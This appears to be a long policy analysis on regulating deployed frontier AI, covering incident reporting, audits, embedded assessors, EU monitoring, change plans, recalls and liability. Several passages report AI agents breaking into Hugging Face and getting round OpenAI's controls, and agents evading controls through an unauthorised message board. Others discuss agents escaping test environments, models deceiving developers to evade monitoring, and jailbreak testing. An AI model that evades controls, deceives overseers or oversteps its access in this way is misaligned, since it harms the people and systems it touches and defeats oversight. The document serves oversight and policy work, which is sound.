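When the clock starts may matter more than how long it runs. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, and a company that is still investigating could argue that it hasn't discovered one yet. In New York it starts, at the latest, once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same trigger.

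| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | On discovery | On a determination or a reasonable belief | On a reasonable belief |
| Who gets the report | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| First yearly summary due | January 2027 | January 2028 | January 2029 |

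The public won't be able to request the reports, because all three laws exempt them from public-records rules. The governor and lawmakers get a yearly summary with anonymised totals. There are so few frontier developers that officials might have to leave out most of what happened in an incident to hide which company had it.

California and New York require every frontier developer to report, but their attorneys general can fine only those with revenues above $500 million for failing to do so. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or $3 million for a repeat violation in New York. A start-up that has trained a frontier model but has few customers must make the same report but faces no such fine for withholding it.

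### What counts as an incident

The three laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. It has to be one of these:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk, defined much as in the FRONTIER Act, materialises and does harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a death or injury results.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

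Only the last of these can happen without harm to anyone. If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, the theft would not be reportable until somebody got hurt, and by then the copies could have spread anywhere.

California said that the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Nobody died or was injured. The agents did get round OpenAI's controls, but the law would also require a finding that they did so deceptively and in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The developer makes that judgement first, and it has a strong incentive to decide that the threshold was not met.

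Governor Gavin Newsom responded on September 18 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026). He gave state agencies until November 16 to recommend changes to the law, including a definition that covers "a range of loss-of-control incidents" (Jefferson Public Radio, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two days after the deadline, the state released "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026).

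### Near misses

The state laws leave out most near misses, which are events that could have done serious harm but didn't. This makes it hard to learn about a rare danger before it does damage.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI agents across the industry escape from their test environments 40 times a year, and that each escape has a 1 in 200 chance of ending in disaster. Officials who hear only about disasters have an 82% chance of getting no reports in the first year, and wait five years on average for their first. Officials who hear about every escape get 40 reports in the first year and can see which test set-ups the agents escaped from.

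The usual objection is that a wider definition would flood the office with trivial reports, and that is a real danger. Anthropic's August search flagged 9.2 million transcripts and found no new incident as serious as those already known. A law that made developers report anything suspicious would be useless. But officials could sort events by what the agent did. If an agent got into a system without authorisation, the developer would file a report within days. If a control blocked the attempt, the developer would add it to a quarterly count, and officials would look into blocked attempts only when the count jumped.

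Developers may also worry that a near-miss report would describe a working attack. It often would, which is a good reason to keep the full report confidential, as the state laws already do for reports of serious incidents.

A harder problem is that a duty that begins only when a developer discovers something gives developers a reason not to look. OpenAI has proposed a partial remedy. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

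That rule would have covered the Hugging Face breach. It would not clearly have covered the unauthorised message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in late May, because the agents were then evading OpenAI's own controls. Yet that near miss gave the company almost two months' warning. A better rule would cover any case in which an agent defeats a limit its developer set, whoever owns the computers.

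### Auditing the developer

An incident report contains only what the company knows and decides to write down. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, but gives the state no systematic way to check that they do. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicted that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) found that the law has no audit mandate, no dedicated regulator and no real-time monitoring.

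Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) take a more favourable view of SB 53 in *Trust but Verify*, a November report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. The title refers to an approach that Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) set out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. Because companies hold most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own precautions and publish the evidence, while public bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues value SB 53 mainly as a way to produce evidence for later laws. They also say that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure that officials learn enough about serious incidents, so even supporters of the law think the checking is incomplete. Several of the report's writers and advisers have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives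 the incident reports, which gives them unusual knowledge of the problem and, in some cases, a stake in the outcome.

Illinois has gone further than California or New York, where legislators dropped a requirement for outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Every large frontier developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor each year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor can see all material reasonably needed for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published.

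The auditor then writes a report on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it departed from the rules and why, and how good its internal controls are. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state.

The state may therefore never see the passages that the developer redacted, even though the law would exempt an unredacted copy from public-records requests. The law limits redactions to matters such as trade secrets and security, and the developer has to describe why it made them. But officials can't check that explanation unless they can read the redacted passages.

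The audit also covers only the section of the act on safety frameworks and transparency reports, not the separate section that requires companies to report incidents. An auditor would check whether a company followed its own procedure for identifying incidents, but wouldn't have to check whether it reported them to the state. The audit can't make up for a weak framework either, because a company that promises little can easily comply.

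Trade secrets seem manageable here, because the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid copying or even note-taking. But an auditor who can't take notes will find it harder to defend an unwelcome conclusion months later.

Paying auditors is a harder problem. Illinois bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars fees that depend on the result. But the developer still chooses the auditor, as companies do under the White House Accord, and can choose a different one the next year. New York already charges large developers shares of the cost of the office that supervises them. A state could collect audit fees the same way and assign the auditors itself, so that an auditor that wrote a harsh report wouldn't lose the client.

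California is regulating AI auditors before requiring audits. Newsom signed two laws on September 9. From 2029, only firms on a state register may audit AI systems for compliance with state law, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. A firm may not evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who was responsible for its subject at the client in the previous 12 months. Independent verification organisations, a voluntary second tier, receive a state credential. Developers don't have to hire either kind of organisation, though an audit may help limit their liability if their systems cause harm.

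Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both laws because national and international standards are still developing. The objection is reasonable, because a developer could need different audits for Illinois and California. Illinois partly addresses this by accepting compliance with an equivalent federal rule, if one is adopted. Newsom's order has made California's deadlines earlier. The state must now publish its criteria for verification organisations by May 1, 2027, and finish the main work on the register by December of that year, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

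### Post-market monitoring in the EU

The state laws apply to the companies that train frontier models. The EU's rules also cover systems that other firms build on those models, through post-market monitoring, which legally requires providers to collect and act on evidence about a product after it is on the market.

Article 72 of the AI Act applies to "high-risk" systems, which the Act identifies mainly by their use. The provider, the company that develops the system and puts it into service under its own name, must write a monitoring plan and keep it with the system's technical documentation. It must collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as the system is in use. Some of the data will come from deployers, the organisations that use the system. Where relevant, the provider must also study how the system interacts with other AI systems, which could catch some of the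 group failures that tests of single agents miss.

The regulator doesn't routinely receive any of this data, but it can ask for the plan and the documentation, and the provider must report serious incidents to it. TRENDS Research & Advisory's *The Post-Deployment Monitoring of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the deadlines as 15 days in most cases, two days for widespread violations and immediately when somebody has died. Deployers must keep the system's logs for at least six months and report serious incidents to the provider and the authorities.

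The article has little effect until the Act's high-risk rules apply. These were due to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed this year to postpone them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for systems in listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and August 2, 2028, for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices.

Even then, the insurer's agent would fall outside Article 72. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not for home insurance. If the company sold life insurance through the same agent, it would need a monitoring plan. Because the company built the agent for its own use, it would be both provider and deployer, and would have to supervise itself in both roles.

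TRENDS Research & Advisory describes a similar problem at a hospital that deploys a clinical decision-support tool built on an outside vendor's model, where each party can say another is responsible. It also cites a 2025 survey in which fewer than half of organisations, and 9% of small companies, monitored their working AI systems for accuracy, drift and misuse. A written plan will not change that unless somebody checks whether the company carries it out. Providers also decide for themselves whether an update is a "substantial modification" that requires a new assessment, and the Act leaves the term vague.

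### Assessors inside the company

Illinois's auditor visits once a year, whereas *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent assessors who stay with the developer. They would usually work in its offices, with access like that of employees who do similar risk assessments or of senior alignment researchers. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and meat plants.

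The assessors would be able to use the company's monitoring systems, test environments and internal models. They could interview staff, join meetings and messaging channels, and read agent logs and incident reports. If the developer refused a request, it would have to tell them why. Their work would cover at least three questions:

- Do the company's monitors watch the important work of its own agents, and does anybody respond to the alerts?
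- Can those agents get past the limits on what they may do?
- Do the models behave deceptively or game their tasks at any stage, including during training?

The assessors would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The developer could redact sensitive passages, but the assessors would keep control of the text and say whether a redaction affected their conclusions. A named senior employee would have to respond, and serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar body. Charnock and colleagues would bring in a government body only for particularly serious or unresolved concerns that the other channels had failed to settle.

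Two pilots show the difference access makes. In one, the METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic and found new weaknesses. In the other, after the Hugging Face breach, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI. They couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the infrastructure data, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. The visit was better than nothing, but it didn't produce an independent account of what had happened.

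Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since committed his company to an ongoing arrangement, and OpenAI's Sam Altman has promised outside evaluators employee-like access. Both promises are voluntary, but California may make something similar compulsory. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists verification organisations inside the laboratories among the proposals that Newsom's experts had to consider.

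Companies have reason to worry about their secrets, because an assessor working on site will see things unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers supervise assessors, keep them away from unrelated work, limit what they take out of the building and require a waiting period before they join a competitor. Charnock and colleagues also argue that on-site work can be safer than remote work, because sensitive material never leaves the building.

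Assessors' independence is harder to protect. An assessor who works alongside the safety team for a year may become reluctant to embarrass it, whoever pays the assessor's salary. Rotating assessors would help, but new ones would lack the familiarity that makes them useful. Public reports would probably help more, because other experts could ask why a finding in one report was missing from a later one.

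Embedded assessors also see only what happens at the developer. Charnock and colleagues focus on how developers use AI internally, and assessors placed there would not notice that an insurer's underwriter had stopped reading the cases the agent referred to him.

### Testing again, and sharing usage data

Government testers can examine a released model from outside the company that developed it. They can open an ordinary account, or download the weights if the model is open. The European Commission can also require access, and CAISI's agreements allow for assessment after release.

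One advantage of an ordinary account over special access is that the tester gets what customers get. If a tester put the same 1,000 questions to a hosted model every month, a sudden change in the answers would show that the developer had altered the model or its filters, even without an announcement. Hidden restrictions like those in Fable 5 might show up this way. The tester would have to keep the questions secret to keep them out of training data. The tester would still learn nothing about the insurer's own tools.

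Usage data could fill some of that gap. In a statement of research priorities from a meeting in Singapore, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) call for monitoring deployed agents to detect coordinated misuse, and for shared reporting of serious cyber incidents that involve AI. A developer could also publish how many of its customers' agents can spend money, how often a person approves their actions, and how often its filters block a request. New York might be able to demand such figures without a new law, because the RAISE Act lets its office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" that promote safety and transparency.

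Privacy is a serious objection to giving regulators conversations, but a much weaker objection to giving them counts. The insurer's applications contain addresses, claims histories and photographs of people's bedrooms, but a regulator can learn that blocked requests have tripled since October without seeing any of these. A rule against publishing figures for very small groups of customers would stop readers from working out what a single firm was doing, and would also protect trade secrets.

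But counts can mislead. A developer that improves its filters will report more blocked requests, and might look worse than a rival that blocks nothing. A more useful approach would be to use OpenAI's method of forecasting misbehaviour from replayed conversations. A developer could give the regulator its forecast before release and the measured rate three months later, without handing over any conversations. To cover agents like the insurer's, it would have to extend the method to API traffic, which OpenAI's study left out.

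### Two halves of one incident

Suppose that on November 3 the developer of the insurer's model changes a filter, which then starts dropping scanned attachments it can't read. Some applications now reach the model without their inspection reports, so the agent prices those houses from the applicants' own descriptions of their roofs. By February 1 the insurer is paying for far more storm damage than it expected.

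| Fact | Insurer | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and tool descriptions | Knows | Receives with every call |
| Policies the agent issued, and their prices | Knows | Sees only the agent's requests |
| Claims that customers made later | Knows | Doesn't know |
| Whether the underwriter read the referred cases | Can find out | Doesn't know |
| The filter change on November 3 | Doesn't know | Knows |
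| Which calls the filter altered | Doesn't know | Knows, while it keeps the logs |
| Whether other customers have the same fault | Doesn't know | Can find out |

Neither company can explain the losses alone, because the insurer sees bad prices and will probably blame its prompt, while the developer sees a filter that works as designed. Bengio and colleagues argue more generally that responsibility for agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and that none of them can make an agent safe alone.

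To join the two halves, both companies need a shared reference for each call. They can use the identifying number that the developer's software gives every call. The insurer would store that number with the policy that resulted from the call, and the developer would store it with a record of what its filter did. At 500 applications a day, the agent has handled 45,000 since the change. If the filter altered 2% of them, the insurer could match the numbers to find the 900 it needs to check again.

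The match works only if both companies still have their records. If the developer deletes its logs after 30 days, it can identify only about 300 of the 900 on February 1. The EU's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be long enough here if it applied to both companies.

No current state law on frontier AI would require this report. The insurer isn't a frontier developer, so in California it can only write in as a member of the public, and officials may choose not to read its report. The developer wouldn't have to report the incident either, because the model didn't help with a weapon, commit a crime or escape control. That would be true even if 400 insurers lost $3 million each, or $1.2 billion in total.

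A report about mispriced roofs should go to an insurance supervisor, who would understand it much better than emergency officials would. In New York, the Department of Financial Services already supervises insurers and houses the RAISE Act's office. The department could require the insurer to report unexplained losses from an automated system, and ask the developer whether anything had changed.

The insurer could send the department the call numbers for the policies that went wrong, and the developer could send the numbers of the calls that its filter had altered. The department needs only the numbers that appear on both lists, so the insurer would not have to disclose its pricing rules or the homeowners' names, and the developer would not have to disclose its filter rules.

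## Powers to act on systems in use

Suppose the department compares the two lists and finds the 900 policies. The developer still has to repair its filter, and the insurer may want to stop its agent from issuing policies until that happens. If either won't act, somebody needs the power to compel it to.

Several instruments can change what a system may do once it is running. They differ mostly in who decides and how long the decision takes.

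| Instrument | What triggers it | Who decides | Speed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-approval after a change | A change that alters the system's risks or purpose | The provider and, for some products, an outside assessor | Slow, because the change waits for the assessment | Firms put off useful updates |
| Advance approval of a range of changes | A planned change that passes agreed tests | The regulator once, then the provider each time | As fast as the provider can test | Only foreseen changes qualify |
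| Staged access | Good results from a small group of users | The developer or the deployer | Days to months for each stage | Everybody else waits |
| Suspension or recall | Evidence of serious danger | A regulator, the developer or the deployer | Hours, for a hosted model | Products built on the model stop working |
| Checks and sign-off before an action | A proposed action that meets a rule | Software or a named employee | Less than a second, or as long as the employee takes | Harmless actions get held up |
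| Duties on deployers | Putting a system to use | The deployer, with a regulator checking later | As fast as the deployer notices a problem | Staff time, which small firms can least spare |
| Liability | Harm that somebody can prove | A court, or the parties in a settlement | Months or years | Some harms exceed what a firm can pay |

### When a change needs a new approval

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must reassess a system after a "substantial modification", and the law treats the modified system as a new one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a change counts if the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

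The provider carries out this assessment itself for most of the high-risk uses that the Act lists, while an outside body assesses higher-risk medical devices. "Re-approval" of a life insurer's agent would therefore mostly mean that the company checked its own work and kept the paperwork, which costs less and protects people less than the term implies.

CERRE applies the definition to a retailer that buys a tool for ranking job applicants. If the retailer's staff start using it to choose employees for promotion, feed it attendance records and add a feature that analyses videos, the change is probably substantial. The case is less clear if they only lower the score an applicant needs, using a setting that the vendor supplied, because the code and training data stay the same but different people get interviews. It is also unclear whether the change is substantial if the vendor replaces the underlying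 model with a newer one. That depends largely on whether the original assessment anticipated the replacement.

Re-approval can miss changes in risk when one system uses another's output. In CERRE's hospital example, one vendor's system estimates how risky an operation is, and another vendor's system uses the estimate to decide how sensitive a patient's alarms should be on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system on newer patients, under a plan it declared in advance, and the system becomes more accurate. The same patient may now get a lower score, and so a later alarm, although the alarm system has not changed. Neither vendor has made a substantial modification, so neither system needs re-approval.

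Small updates can also add up to a substantial change, so CERRE suggests checking for this periodically, though it worries about the extra paperwork.

The definition also matters for old systems. HumanXAI (2026), a newsletter, points out that systems already on the market when the high-risk rules begin stay exempt unless somebody substantially modifies them. A vendor could launch a hiring tool in November 2027, a month before the rules begin, and stay exempt for years by avoiding major changes, even if an update would make the tool fairer.

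### Approving changes in advance

The American medical regulator, the FDA, has the most developed system for handling constant updates. By June 2026 it had cleared or authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning, according to *AEGIS*, a paper on monitoring such devices. A manufacturer generally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get a set of future changes approved along with the device.

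The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes how to write one, and the current version, which the FDA issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts:

- Description of modifications: a list of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make, how often, whether software will apply them automatically, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
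- Modification protocol: how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and install the update, with pass marks that it sets beforehand.
- Impact assessment: the benefits and risks of the changes, and what the manufacturer will do to reduce the risks.

The manufacturer tests each listed change, records the result, and installs the change only if it passes. The tests compare each new version with both the previous one and the original, because a device compared only with its previous version could get slightly worse at every update without ever failing.

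The FDA's hypothetical examples show how narrow a plan can be. In one, software raises an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. Its plan allows retraining to reduce false alarms, provided that the software still catches nearly as many real emergencies. The retrained model can also predict emergencies before they start, but the manufacturer can't sell it for that purpose without a new review, because the plan contained no test of predictions. In another example, the manufacturer of software that recommends ventilator settings makes exactly the change its plan lists, but needs a new review because it has to judge the results against a different standard from the one it promised.

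Fibresolve helps doctors diagnose a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports an update to it made under an authorised plan. The new version had to meet the original's targets for detecting the disease and for ruling it out. The developers did not use any patient's data for both training and testing, and they checked that the update did not make results materially worse for particular groups of patients.

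Congress has put these plans into law. The FDA's instructions for writing them are only guidance, but a manufacturer must follow its plan once the agency authorises it. Selling a device changed in breach of its plan is generally illegal, and the FDA can seize the device or go to court.

The EU AI Act has a similar exemption for changes that a provider defines in its original assessment. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* observes, so a vague definition could exempt almost any change.

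### A change plan for the insurer

No regulator requires such a plan for home insurance, but suppose the insurer agrees one with its supervisor anyway. The plan covers newer versions of the same developer's model, minor rewording of the system prompt, and any cut in the agent's permissions. Before each change, the insurer runs the agent on 400 past applications that its underwriters have priced by hand and that it has not used in writing the prompt. The agent must price at least 97% of them within 5% of the underwriters' price, refer every case above its limit, and do no worse on flats and old houses than the version the supervisor first approved.

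| Change | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A newer model version passes every test | Goes ahead | The plan lists new versions |
| A newer model version misprices flats | Stays off | It fails a pass mark |
| The policy limit falls from $500,000 to $250,000 | Goes ahead | It cuts a permission |
| The policy limit rises to $1 million | New review | It adds a permission |
| The prompt gains a line about clearing the queue quickly | New review | It may change how readily the agent acts, which is more than rewording |
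| The agent gets a tool that cancels policies | New review | The plan has no test for cancellations |
| The agent starts insuring landlords | New review | The customers and the risks are new |
| Another AI model's prices replace the underwriters' in the tests | New review | The insurer has changed the standard it promised to use |

People will argue most about changes to the prompt, because Cartagena and Teixeira found that seemingly minor rewording can change how an agent uses its tools. The safest rule is to run all the tests after any edit, even a corrected comma, because 400 runs take much less effort than arguing over which edits are minor.

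The plan would still have missed the developer's filter change on November 3, because the insurer didn't know anything had changed. Running the same 400 applications every Monday would probably have caught it within a week, if the sample included scanned reports.

### Staged access and rollback

Developers can also limit who gets a model, watch what happens and then widen access. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, began in April with roughly 50 organisations. By June these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations, subject to conditions. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in October the company moved the partners into a broader programme with three tiers, where security teams apply for the tier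 that suits their work.

The same model can serve different tiers. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal site mythos.one, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with different safeguards, as were the versions before them. A developer can therefore move a customer between tiers without retraining anything.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, found the April restriction justified. Its drawback is that organisations outside the programme have the same flaws in their software but have to wait for others to fix them. The developer also picks the partners. Under the June executive order, the government would help choose them for covered models, so a company's best customers might not automatically come first.

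Deployers can also introduce a change in stages. In *AI Application Operations*, a framework by Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues (2026) based on work with Swedish companies and public agencies, each project moves from a trial to a small working version to a full rollout, and must meet a threshold before each step. The researchers treat these thresholds as provisional, because only real use shows whether a system works.

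A small first stage exposes few customers to a faulty version, but evidence about that version builds up slowly. If the insurer sends 1% of its 500 daily applications to a new version, it needs 60 days to collect 300 cases. If none of the 300 shows a failure, the rule of three gives about 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. Sending 10% would take only six days, but would expose ten times as many customers each day.

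Rollback means returning to the previous version when the new one does badly. The FDA asks device manufacturers whether they have criteria and a plan for this. The insurer may be able to roll back in minutes if the developer still offers the old version. Rollback won't undo the policies that the new version has already issued, so the insurer has to record which version issued each policy, and an underwriter has to review those issued by the new one.

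Developers often route some users to an unreleased version of a model to compare it with the current one, and EU law complicates this. CERRE notes that the AI Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market but not "testing in real-world conditions". The Act allows such tests for high-risk systems under rules that include a written plan and the consent of the people involved. It seems to have no equivalent rules for general-purpose models, so it isn't clear whether a rollout to 1% of users counts as a test or a release.

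### Switching off a model that other firms use

Anthropic received the Fable 5 directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive applied only to foreign nationals, but to comply, Anthropic cut off all users worldwide, including Americans, as Siddiqui (2026) reported in *The US government just forced Anthropic to pull its most advanced AI*. The company presumably couldn't tell the nationality of the person behind each account.

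Earlier testing hadn't prevented it. In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the British institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak.

The recall would have left an insurer whose agent ran on Fable 5 with 500 applications a day and no system to process them. If an underwriter needs half an hour for each, the work would take 250 hours a day, or about 31 people whom the insurer may no longer employ. Anthropic's other models stayed available, so the insurer could have switched to one of them that evening, but nobody would have tested the new configuration.

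The same recall would push every other customer to make the same untested switch at once. Once the EU's high-risk rules apply, a life insurer's switch might also count as a substantial modification. A regulator could then put hundreds of firms in breach of one rule by enforcing another. The simplest protection is for a firm to name a fallback model in its change plan and keep that model's test results up to date. Regulators could help by letting firms switch to a tested fallback during a recall and file the paperwork afterwards.

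Anthropic objected that a possible narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a commercial model, according to Engadget's *Anthropic blocks all customers' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. The company had an obvious interest, but its objection is sound up to a point. The British institute's record suggests that testers can jailbreak any model, so if any jailbreak were a trigger, officials could recall whichever model they liked. A better trigger is what the jailbreak lets somebody do. Officials should be able to shut a model off immediately, and deal with the insurers later, if the jailbreak gives people working help with a pathogen. They can wait a week for a fix if it helps people find minor flaws that other models can find anyway.

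Officials can also take steps short of a recall, such as ordering a developer to block one kind of request or suspend one customer's account. When the problem is limited to a single deployment, the fastest response is usually for the deployer to take away one of the system's tools. Within a minute, the insurer could stop its agent from issuing policies while still letting it draft them for underwriters to approve.

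### Logs, checks and human sign-off

EU law goes furthest in regulating what a system does from moment to moment. Providers of high-risk systems will have to build in automatic logging and design the systems so that people can oversee and stop them. The AI Act requires explicit sign-off only for remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

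European data protection law already lets people ask for a human to review certain fully automated decisions, including ones about contracts. A homeowner could use it to challenge the agent's refusal. But the review happens after the decision, and a homeowner whose price is too low won't ask for one.

Neither of these laws, nor the American state laws on frontier models, requires software to check each proposed action just before an agent takes it. Runtime control is still voluntary for companies. The draft SAFE AI Act would let CAISI require a particular level of human oversight, but it would apply to frontier models, not to every firm that builds an agent on one.

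A more ambitious proposal would limit an agent's independence directly. In *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, Boddy and Joseph (2025) want to measure how rigidly a system holds to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking anyone, and how persistently it pursues a goal when it meets obstacles. They would measure these qualities with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and use the same technique to adjust them. Regulators could then set a ceiling for all agents, with lower limits for hospitals than for research assistants. Boddy and Joseph have not yet tested the idea. An insurer that rents its model couldn't apply it alone, because it has no access to the model's internals. Limiting an agent's independence also wouldn't stop it from making factual errors, such as misreading the age of a roof.

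Human sign-off is easier to write into a rule than to carry out well. Suppose the insurer requires a signature on every policy above $250,000, and 100 of the 500 daily applications need one. Reviewing them at six minutes each takes ten hours a day, more than one underwriter can manage. If the company doesn't hire a second, the first will start to skim the applications.

The insurer can use its logs to check whether underwriters read the applications they approve. If the median approval takes eight seconds, at least half are approved too quickly to have been read. The insurer could also slip in a few applications with known errors each week and count how many the underwriter catches. If a law required sign-off without any such check, underwriters would mostly sign without reviewing the applications.

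### Deployers' duties and liability

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) explains that the EU Act binds companies that deploy AI systems as well as those that build them, with the same maximum fines for both. A company that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions and assign a competent person to oversee it. If the company has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

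A deployer can also become a provider, with a provider's much heavier duties, by giving a system a high-risk purpose. A company does this when it turns a general-purpose chatbot into a tool that filters job applicants. CERRE finds the ordinary cases harder. If personnel staff use the company's chatbot to summarise CVs and then rank the candidates themselves, it isn't clear whether the company has become a provider. It is even less clear when an agent with wide access begins such work on its own as part of a broader task, because nobody chose the purpose.

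Liability is useful when nobody foresaw the failure, because a court can award damages for a harm that no rule mentioned. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A California law in force since January 2026, AB 316, similarly bars companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

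Victims still have to show what went wrong, and a defendant can pay only what it has. As Khan argues, damages also come too late for the worst harms. In the case of the mispriced roofs, the victim is the insurer. The EU's new product liability rules, which member states must adopt by December 9, 2026, cover software but compensate individuals, mainly for injury and damaged property. The insurer would therefore have to rely on its contract with the developer, and software contracts often cap damages.

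Boddy and Joseph propose that regulators require a minimum level of insurance, with premiums that rise with an agent's independence. They point out that car insurers once pushed manufacturers towards airbags. But insurers of AI agents will have few past losses from which to price a rare disaster, whereas car insurers had data on many crashes.

### Slow fixes, small firms and blame

Requiring re-approval can delay a fix as easily as it delays a mistake. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, an article from November 2026, reports that the cost of reassessment often leads European manufacturers to sell devices with a model that never changes, even though patients and clinical practice change. *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*, a white paper by surgeons, predicts bottlenecks if there are no change plans. But these plans help only with foreseen changes,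 and manufacturers can hardly foresee the fix for a fault they haven't found. The FDA Group, a consultancy, says changes that address safety problems or recalls don't belong in a plan.

One answer is to let firms tighten first and report afterwards. If the insurer finds that its agent relies too heavily on what applicants tell it, it should be able to lower the policy limit that afternoon and send its supervisor the test results within, say, ten days. Fixes that loosen a setting or add a tool would have to wait. Tighter settings can also do harm, and the filter that dropped scanned attachments may well have looked like a precaution. The firm should therefore still have to submit its test results, along with a way to roll back the change.

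Small deployers have a fair complaint about the cost of testing, which is mostly the cost of preparing the answer key. The personal site gives Fable 5.1's price as $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written (a token is a piece of text, often shorter than a word). If a run of the insurance agent reads 100,000 tokens and writes 4,000, it costs $1.20, so 400 runs cost $480. But an underwriter who needs half an hour to price each house will spend 200 hours on 400 of them, which a five-person brokerage can't do.

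Size is a poor basis for an exemption because a small brokerage's agent can issue a bad $500,000 policy as easily as a large company's. It makes more sense to tie the duties to what the agent is allowed to do. A brokerage whose agent only drafts quotes for a person to send could have very light duties. One that wants an agent to commit money could buy a packaged system from a vendor that has built the answer key once for hundreds of customers. The vendor would do most of the testing, and the brokerage would only have to use the system as instructed and report what went wrong.

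That leaves the question of who answers for a fault that neither firm can see alone. The EU's AI Act partly answers it by treating whoever substantially modifies a high-risk system as its new provider and requiring the original provider to cooperate. CERRE identifies two gaps. First, the original provider doesn't have to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, which a developer could easily do in its terms of service. A separate duty on suppliers of components has no such exception, and it is unclear how the two rules fit together. Second, the Act doesn't seem to require a firm that modifies a system to tell the original provider.

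None of this would settle the case of November 3, when the developer changed a filter and the insurer changed nothing. Contracts could do more if the insurer insisted on a fixed model version, notice of any change to the filters, and matching call numbers in both firms' logs. A small company buying from a frontier developer probably can't negotiate such terms, so the law could usefully set a minimum. The law could also let harmed customers claim the full amount from either firm and leave the two firms to divide the cost. Each firm would then have a reason to keep records that prove the other's share.

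### Which instrument for which failure

A regulator with a limited budget should start from the kind of failure it most wants to prevent.

| Failure | Example | Instrument best placed to catch it | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe capability | A model gives useful help with a pathogen | Testing before release, followed by staged access | A later discovery calls for suspension, which works only for hosted models |
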